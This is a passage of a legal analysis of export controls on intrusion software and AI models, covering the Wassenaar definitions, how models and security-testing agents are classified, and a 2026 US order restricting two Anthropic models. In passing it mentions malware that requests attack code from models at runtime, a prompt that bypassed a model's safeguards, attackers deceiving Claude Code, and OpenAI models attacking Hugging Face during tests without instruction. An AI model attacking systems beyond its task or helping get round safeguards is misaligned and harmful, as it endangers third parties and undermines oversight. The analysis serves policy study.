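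A control list describes products by their technical features, and exporters must check their products against those descriptions. Each entry on the US Commerce Control List has a code, such as 4D004, where 4 stands for computers and D for software. The letter A would mean equipment, and E would mean technology, which is information for developing, producing or using something. If a product matches an entry, the exporter checks whether the destination requires a license and whether a *license exception*, a standing permission for certain exports, applies. Products that fall under the regulations but match no entry are labeled EAR99, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). They usually need no license unless the destination, recipient or use is restricted.

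Many of the descriptions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 member states in 2015, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. India joined in 2017. The members agree on changes to their control list by consensus each December. They published an updated list on December 5, 2025, as the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reported. The European Union copies the entries into an annex that binds all its member states directly, according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025).

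### The definition, element by element

The American regulations still contain the 2013 definition of intrusion software, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. The definition has two parts, and a program must satisfy both.

Under the first part of the definition, the software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to overcome protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code from running in unsafe ways, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area.

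The second part of the definition requires the program either to extract or modify data, or to change the normal course of another program so that the other program carries out "externally provided instructions". The latter describes most exploits, which are pieces of code or input that use a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants.

The definition does not mention crime, harm or permission, so an exploit counts as intrusion software whether a spy uses it or a tester uses it with a client's consent. A program that copies files without trying to evade detection or defeat protections is not intrusion software, however much damage the theft does. The definition also excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

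The regulations define software as programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". PromptLock's generated scripts run from memory and need never be written to disk, so an exporter could argue that they are never fixed. This argument would not help the exporter much, because the program that requests the scripts is certainly fixed.

### Why intrusion software itself is not on the list

The control lists restrict equipment, software and technology related to intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021).

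| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for those purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing items in 4A005 or 4D004 |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |
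| No entry | Intrusion software itself |

In a presentation included in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a British official explained why the list does not cover intrusion software itself. Each instance of intrusion software is different, and if the list covered it, any infected device could be an export violation. A traveler who took an infected laptop through an airport might break the law without knowing it. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) compares this approach with the older encryption rules, which also cover products that use encryption but not encryption itself.

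The same presentation shows the kind of attack the drafters had in mind, in which the attacker generates malicious code "offline" and then goes online to deliver it to the target. The attacker's toolkit generates the code, and a company that sells the toolkit abroad can apply for a license. When malware requests commands from a model at runtime, the model generates them during the attack, often on the servers of a company that sold the attacker only general access to it.

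The *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover programs that fit both descriptions. For example, a payload on a victim's computer may be intrusion software and also be designed to generate, command or deliver more of it. The bureau treats such a program as intrusion software, so 4D004 does not apply. It also says that the rule does not restrict sending an exploit to a computer abroad, and that hacking itself is outside the regulations unless the hacker also exports something on the list. The undirected intrusions of 2026 were therefore not export violations merely because a model sent an exploit to somebody else's server.

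### From the 2015 proposal to the 2021 rule

The 2013 entries covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, terms that also describe much ordinary security work. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to require a license for exports to every destination except Canada. The Federal Register notice listed penetration-testing products as covered and treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials would normally have refused a license for anything with *zero-day* capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, or *rootkit* capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence. They could also have demanded parts of the source code.

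In almost 300 comments on the proposal, many commenters objected that the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately, that licensing would delay legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. An American researcher might have needed a license to privately explain to a German manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its product. Katie Moussouris, who served on the American technical expert group that renegotiated the text, writes for Luta Security that the group negotiated for years before winning exemptions for defensive activity.

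The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. "Command and control" replaced the wording about operation and communication. One note exempted technology that people exchange for *vulnerability disclosure* (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them) or *cyber incident response* (sharing necessary information about an incident with those responsible for handling it). Another note exempted software that only delivers authorized updates. The negotiators kept the word "generation", which would matter much more once language models could write exploits.

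The United States adopted the revised entries in October 2021, effective January 19, 2022, together with License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE lets exporters send the listed items to most destinations without applying for a license. It does not cover embargoed countries, most dealings with governments on a list of countries of concern, or many private customers in a shorter list of countries that includes China. In China, banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can generally receive the items that relate to intrusion software, and other private recipients can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the whole rule to produce only about 170 more license applications a year.

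The export control describes intrusion software in technical terms, but ACE also depends on the exporter's state of mind, much as the tool offences do. An exporter cannot rely on ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect a computer system without its owner's permission. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of facts.

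### Which penetration-testing products need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the entries cover a penetration-testing product if its makers specially designed or modified it to launch exploits or other malware that meet the definition. The entries do not cover port scanners and packet sniffers, which map or record network traffic, or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them.

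The guidance adds that a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools also falls outside the definition. This seems more generous than the definition itself, under which a program can also qualify by defeating protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools might detect a tester's exploit that still defeats a countermeasure by breaking out of a sandbox. A company that relied on the guidance would have a good argument, but asking the bureau for a formal classification would be safer.

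Many commercial testing products are classified under the older encryption entry, 5D002, instead of 4D004 because they also encrypt data or crack passwords. If that function is usable, 5D002 takes priority even if the product matches the wording of 4D004. 5D002 also has its own license exception.

Whether a tester needs an export license also depends on how the tester uses the product. Running it against a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export. According to the bureau, a tester who writes software "on the fly" during an exercise and runs it on the client's machine abroad does not necessarily export it, but downloading a controlled tool onto the client's network before use could require a license. An AI agent that writes and runs a new script at each step works much like the tester who writes software during the exercise.

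### Published software

The regulations do not cover software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The exclusion has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a firearm, but none for hacking tools. The British official's examples of uncontrolled items included open-source penetration-testing software.

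If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and pass on, 4D004 generally does not cover the model, even if the developer trained it only to write exploits. A company that sells the same model only to vetted customers may need a license. Export law treats the more careful distributor more strictly because a license is of little use once anyone can download the product. The same exclusion would apply to Hexstrike and Strix, the openly available testing tools that a suspected Chinese group misused, subject to the encryption exception.

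### What "specially designed" means

Under the American regulations, an item can count as "specially designed" if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the list entry. Software made for use in or with certain listed equipment can also qualify. The regulations then exclude several kinds of item, including general-purpose software, meaning software developed with no knowledge that it was for use in or with a particular commodity or type of commodity. The developer must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, and loses the exclusion if there are none.

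The regulations illustrate the first step with a garage door opener. A separate entry covers electrical devices specially designed to set off explosives. An opener could be used to send explosives a signal, but it falls outside the entry because its short range and simple encoding suit a garage. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would be covered. There must therefore be a direct causal link between the item's properties and the listed function, one that is "central or special", rather than just an ability to perform that function.

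Having other uses does not by itself exempt a product, since the regulations allow for different products sharing the relevant properties. 4D004 also covers software "modified" for the listed purposes, a word the 2015 proposal did not include in this entry. The release for general-purpose software applies to the term "specially designed", so it may not protect a general product that somebody later modifies to generate intrusion software.

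### Prompt-only malware

LameHug steals data, so it meets the second part of the definition of intrusion software. Whether it meets the first part is less certain. Its disguise as an image generator was meant to fool a person, and the commands it requested were ones an administrator might type. An official could argue that its developers left the commands out of the file partly to get past antivirus software, but would need evidence of that motive. PROMPTFLUX more clearly meets the first part because its developers designed it to keep rewriting itself so that antivirus software would not recognize it.

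No export-control entry covers the malware, whether or not it is intrusion software. If it is, it remains outside the entries even if it requests more intrusion software from a model while it runs. If neither the malware nor the code it requests evades detection or defeats protective measures, it has no connection to the entries at all. Ordinary malware is treated the same way, so runtime generation changes little here.

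A kit sold for building and controlling malware that generates its harmful behavior at runtime would fall under 4D004 if the malware met the definition of intrusion software, whether the kit inserted finished attack code or prompts. Prompts sold separately might count as "technology" for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c, a term that fits a page of instructions better than "software" does. No published decision appears to address this.

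### General-purpose models

A model that writes a working exploit is generating intrusion software in any ordinary sense of the words, at least if the exploit defeats a protection. It is much more doubtful that the developer specially designed the model to generate such software.

The developer would argue that the model writes exploits because it is good at reading and writing code, just as a garage door opener can send signals because that is how it opens doors. Moussouris supports this point, arguing that developers cannot remove the ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

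Some developers, however, deliberately train their models to hack and measure the result. An official might separate hacking skill from general programming skill by borrowing from the definition of a related term, "required". In the definition's example, a product needs a license if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Three production methods together reach only 399, and two more push the product past the limit, so only those two are "required" for the controlled product. By analogy, general training in programming would resemble the first three methods, and training on exploits the last two. A developer could test this by comparing models trained with and without the exploits. But the finished model contains the results of both kinds of training, and the regulations do not specify how much training on exploits makes the whole model specially designed.

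The release for general-purpose software would probably protect an ordinary AI assistant. Its developer did not build it for a particular type of commodity and should have marketing plans that show this. Knowing that criminals misuse the model does not defeat the release, because the relevant knowledge concerns what the software is for use with. 4D004 is better read as not covering general-purpose models. The American government has used other means to control them, including a 2025 entry for the weights of some closed models and a June 2026 order to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order did not rely on the intrusion-software entries.

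It is also unclear whether a model is software or technology. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann concludes that it could be either. To be controlled as technology, a model would have to be "required" for a listed item. Basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail that test because they have so many uses. Brockmann suggests looking for evidence at each stage of development, since the choice and labeling of training data increasingly reveal what the developer wants the model to do. He says this works for specialized models but not for off-the-shelf ones, and warns that controlling all transfers of widely usable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

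Most customers never receive the model, but send prompts to the developer's servers and get text back. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The model's reply is harder to classify. A finished exploit is uncontrolled, but an unpublished explanation of how to develop one could be controlled technology under 4E001.c, unless it served vulnerability disclosure or incident response. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt.

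### Models fine-tuned to write exploits

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Suppose an American company fine-tunes a model to write exploits that get past common protections, then sells the model files to foreign security firms. 4D004 most likely applies because the company has modified the model for the generation of intrusion software, and its training data, test results and sales material would all show that purpose. ACE would still allow many of the sales.

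Less focused changes are harder to classify. A company that fine-tunes a model only to find vulnerabilities has made something closer to a scanner. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals has modified it, and it may now write exploits it used to refuse, but the hobbyist may have wanted answers about medicine or sex. The entry covers modification *for* generation, so an official would need evidence of that purpose. If the hobbyist publishes the result, as most do, the question no longer matters.

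A commercial laboratory faces a similar problem if it trains a special version of its general model to help approved defenders prove that flaws are exploitable. Its purpose is defensive, but the entry does not distinguish between generating intrusion software for defense and generating it for crime. The company would have to argue that it had improved a general skill, or rely on a license exception.

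### Security-testing agents

A security-testing agent is the AI product most likely to fall under 4D004, because it is built to attack. If it launches exploits that defeat protections and then extracts data, it matches the Commerce Department's description of a covered testing product, whereas an agent that only scans for flaws does not. A vendor that keeps the agent on American servers can run tests for clients abroad without sending any listed item out of the country.

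Classifying an agent is harder than classifying an older testing product, which comes with a library of exploits that an engineer can check against the definition. An agent may come with no exploits and write them as needed. Many agents also let the customer choose the model, so the same agent might evade antivirus software with one model and fail with another. The vendor's instructions to the model are probably the best evidence. An agent told to avoid setting off alarms has an evasive purpose even if it is bad at avoiding them, but stealth that the model comes up with by itself is weaker evidence of what the vendor designed.

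The framework the spies built around Claude Code in 2025 could qualify for similar reasons. A company that sold such a framework abroad could not defend itself by pointing out that the model inside was general-purpose, because the company would have designed the rest of the product to direct attacks.

### Intended use in European law

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 contains the same Wassenaar entries and adds a *catch-all*, a rule for products that are not on the list. Article 5 applies to cyber-surveillance items, defined as items specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a license if the authorities have informed it that such an item is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian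 law. If the exporter learns of such an intended use through its own checks, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

The catch-all covers some products that the definition of intrusion software misses. For example, an agent that covertly sorts through activists' messages for a security service that already has their passwords may not defeat any protection. Its vendor must still report the planned sale if it designed the agent for that work and knows who the targets are. The catch-all does not cover ordinary crime, so it excludes ransomware kits. It also excludes a general-purpose agent that a repressive government buys off the shelf, because Article 5 requires special design as well as a harmful use.

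Other catch-all controls depend only on the use or the user, but SIPRI describes them as covering mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Brockmann proposes extending the military controls to more high-risk destinations and users, publishing guidance on when a model is "required" or "specially designed", and adding list entries for particular AI technologies, such as facial recognition. New entries with measurable limits would be easier to apply than the present wording, but at Wassenaar every member, including Russia, would have to agree to them. Enforcement would remain difficult because someone can send a model abroad in an ordinary file transfer, and investigators may need digital forensics to prove it.

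## Controlling the model itself: export orders and capability thresholds

The United States can add items to its own control list without the consent of the other Wassenaar members. In January 2025 it listed the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them. It never enforced that entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use two named models. Both models went offline around the world for 18 days. Neither measure depended on what a model was designed for, so the arguments about special design did not arise. Export law was difficult to apply because it mostly covers sending things, and an AI company's customers normally receive the model's answers but never the model itself.

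### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for model weights. The bureau chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and working them out can be much easier than training new weights. Officials worried that advanced models would help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and would support powerful offensive cyber operations. They also quoted a 2024 presidential memorandum warning that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent".

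The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need almost four months to do that many. Exporters needed a license for every destination, although an exception covered some allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the bureau also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones. As a result, the entry would stop covering some closed models whenever somebody published a stronger open model.

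The bureau tried to close some gaps by extending the control to certain weights produced abroad. It also told American cloud companies, in a passage reprinted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, to watch for foreign-owned customers who wanted help training such a model. But the entry did not cover a foreigner who sent prompts to a model on an American server, because the weights stayed on that server.

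Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although many accounts date its rescission to that announcement. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. BIS did not formally rescind the original rule until November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

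Entry 4E091 was therefore still law when the department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department did not use it. Officials would have had to revive a rule they had publicly disowned, and the rule would have given them control only over the model's weights, which Anthropic was not sending to its customers.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

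On June 12, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a notice that a specific company now needs a license for stated exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, because they take effect immediately and without public comment. This one required a license before Anthropic exported either model or transferred it to a foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The requirement covered even transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents.

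Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said it amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It described the vulnerabilities Fable found as minor and already known. In later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce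 the one exploit.

Anthropic had a stake in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. When members of Congress questioned Kessler in July, he said the government does its own assessments of frontier models (S&P Global, 2026).

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. The report has a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Anthropic's defenders suspected a political motive because the administration had blacklisted the company on national security grounds earlier in the year,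 after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he kept the right to change the list at any time. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.

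Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, in a letter and in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a customer who sued over the order, so it is hardly neutral, but its objection is fair.

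### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item the regulations cover, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

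The first ground depends on whether a model is "technology", meaning information needed to make or use something else, such as the plans for a jet engine. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify what Anthropic's models were technology for. The regulations list "models" as a form that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, well before anyone would have had systems like Fable in mind.

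Rozenshtein thinks weights are the best fit for the "technology" category, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The bureau seems to have agreed in 2025, when it listed weights under an entry with the letter E, which stands for technology, but in the same document it described AI models as "software programs".

The label matters for foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there is a *deemed export* to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. If a model's weights are closer to object code than to technology, the department could not use the rule to keep them from a Canadian engineer in California. Lutnick's other ground covers "any item", which includes software, but it still requires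 an export.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have escaped both grounds by invoking the exclusion for published software. This argument seems weak because, although many people could use Fable, none could download it and pass it on.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The main obstacle for the government is the bureau's own opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on remote use. In 2009 the bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau's position applied to hosted software only if foreign users could not download the program and received no license key. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely relied on the three opinions,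 which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

The bureau may change these interpretations because they are its own. A court would expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, and a letter that simply treats access as an export does neither. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to move from controlling transfers of technology to controlling mere use.

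The bureau's 2016 rule on releases also does not help the government. According to the Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in the rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not Fable's weights, architecture or source code.

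The government's best reply rests on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models in this way. If enough answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, a company that answers prompts in bulk is transferring something valuable even though the weights never move. The Harvard Law Review objects that a skilled programmer can also, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. This objection is good for users in the United States but less good for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country has always been an export.

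Distillation still cannot justify the whole order. It takes a massive number of queries, so it supports limiting or investigating bulk users, but it is a poor reason to cut off a customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a single answer may be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use listed items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It is also closer to what officials feared in June. But Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not identify any kind of answer or any listed item that the answers would help to develop.

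To justify banning all of the model's answers because some are controlled, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which is a question of fact. Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and the company says the Commerce Department's testing center found its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the new filter.

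The order had a stronger legal basis for the foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Applying it to these employees could also do the most harm to security. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

Five months later, in November, the bureau took a different approach in a general rule on remote access. It tied the license requirement to the chips, so it did not have to decide whether an AI company exports anything by answering a prompt. The rule is aimed at companies based in China, Macau and other countries of concern that rent computing power from data centers elsewhere. An exporter of advanced chips needs a license if it knows that they will go into a data center supplying such a company with significant computing power. If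 the data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator may also need a license. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old opinions without entirely overturning them.

### From military intelligence to every foreign national

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, whereas Lutnick's order also applied to civilians in other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

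The government could defend the breadth of the order by pointing to the word "diversion". A Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a third country, and Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality. This is a reasonable argument against limiting the order to accounts in Russia and China. It is a much weaker justification for the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff, whose identities the company knew, and it is hard to reconcile with the provision's reference to specific exports.

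The department would probably have to base the worldwide part of the order on section 4817, which requires an interagency and public-notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether he had tested them against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not need one. He may be right about letters under section 744.22, but that would not exempt the department from the requirements in section 4817.

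One provision let the department act quickly but only against a risk from certain countries, while the other had no country restriction but required a slower process. Citing both does not obviously remove the limits of either. Based on the published arguments, the department had a plausible case for controlling the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users.

### A lawsuit without a ruling and a bill without a Senate vote

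On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models' answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from certain emergency trade restrictions. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

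Congress could settle the question of remote use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the department regulate a foreign person's network access to an item under American export jurisdiction if the Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Like the Hawley and Murphy bill, it will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it.

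Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt. The Senate sponsors claim only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

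The bill would not have fixed every defect in the June order. The model would still have to be an item under American jurisdiction. The bill also amends ten sections of the Act but not section 4817, so the department would have to use its more general powers to control access to an emerging technology.

The power has been effective despite the legal doubts, as Anthropic obeyed within hours. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2 order. Under that process, developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. However, the process is voluntary only in a limited sense if a company that stays out of it may receive a letter like Anthropic's.

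### Naming the model

The June order named the models it covered. This is the quickest method, and the company that receives the letter knows at once which models are affected. Officials need only believe that a model has dangerous hacking ability, without having to define that ability.

An order that names one model doesn't cover other models with the same ability. While Fable was offline, customers could still use GPT-5.5, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. A new version under another name may need another letter. Naming a model also makes it easy to single out a company for the wrong reasons, because officials don't have to state a standard that would apply to its competitors.

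### Counting operations and parameters

A developer can estimate the number of computing operations before training begins, and an official can check the estimate against records of chips and running time without examining the model.

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers a huge model that is mediocre at hacking but misses a small one trained intensively on exploits. It can also miss a model distilled from a larger one's answers, since most of the computation went into the larger model. A user can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time, which does not change its training compute. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that leading developers were increasing their scale by several multiples each year, so a threshold that covers a handful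 of models at first will later cover many ordinary ones.

China is considering a similar threshold. The draft thresholds in its Announcement No. 48 of October 2026 include 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 operations, the latter being the same figure as in the abandoned American rule. The draft also has entries on agents and offensive cyber capability. The thresholds are not yet in force, but a registration duty is.

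Parameters are even easier to count than operations, but they measure a model's size and not how long it was trained, so a developer could stay below 2 trillion parameters by training a smaller model for longer. Entries on agents and offensive cyber ability address the danger more directly, but they raise harder questions about who counts as an agent's maker and how to measure the ability.

### Measuring the ability

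A threshold based on measured hacking ability would cover the small specialized model and exempt the large harmless one. To apply it, officials would have to decide what to test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so they would score the same in a test of the weights but not in a test of the products, because Fable refuses much of what Mythos will do. In the letter of June 26, Lutnick released Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, first. Releasing it first is sensible if the decision depends on who receives the product, but makes no sense if it depends on what the product can do.

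Officials also have to decide what to compare the score with. Hoefer distinguishes a control that applies whenever a model has a sensitive ability from one that applies only if the model materially adds to what an adversary can already get. Anthropic's defense in June relied on the second standard. The 2025 rule also used a version of it by excluding closed models weaker than the best open ones.

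Comparing a model with others keeps controls rare and spares companies from needing a license for something any foreigner can download. But it requires officials to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise. He also takes seriously the argument for acting early, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. That argument is much stronger for weights than for access. A developer cannot recall a file from a foreign server, but it can cut off a customer, as Anthropic did to all of its Fable customers in one evening. An export rule could therefore reasonably require a license for weights at a lower level of ability than for remote use.

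The June 2 order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents companies from planning around the limit. Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical parameters in a temporary category of the control list.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A regulator could use the first two measures to assess models themselves, although the companies writing the scale would then be regulated by it.

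### The four test cases

These controls apply to the model that prompt-only malware queries. PromptLock and LameHug both used open-weight models, which the 2025 rule did not cover. gpt-oss-20b, with roughly 20 billion parameters, is also far below China's draft figure. A capability threshold might cover an open model, but only if the developer needed the license before publishing it.

**Directed agents.** A control on model weights would not have stopped the spies who used Claude Code in 2025, because they did not need the weights. A rule on access, like the June order, would cover them, but they lied to Claude about working for security firms and would presumably have lied to Anthropic about their nationality. Under an access rule, a provider that cannot verify what its customers tell it must either let such people in or, as in June, shut everyone out.

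All of these methods are poorly suited to preventing an undirected intrusion. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, from machines OpenAI controlled. A license requirement might have kept a foreign employee from running those tests, but the risk of a breakout would have been the same with an American running them.

A security-testing agent depends on its underlying model, so a vendor that had built one on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight. Testing only the model against a capability threshold could also underestimate what the finished agent can do, because the vendor adds tools, instructions and a way of dividing up the work. Testing the whole agent would be more accurate, but the result would hold only until the customer switched to another model.

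## Product and defect: strict liability for what a system does later

Unlike a license requirement, which can keep some people from getting a model, product liability can compensate people the model has harmed. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone harmed by an agent that nobody told to attack could therefore win compensation even though prosecutors lack evidence of intent.

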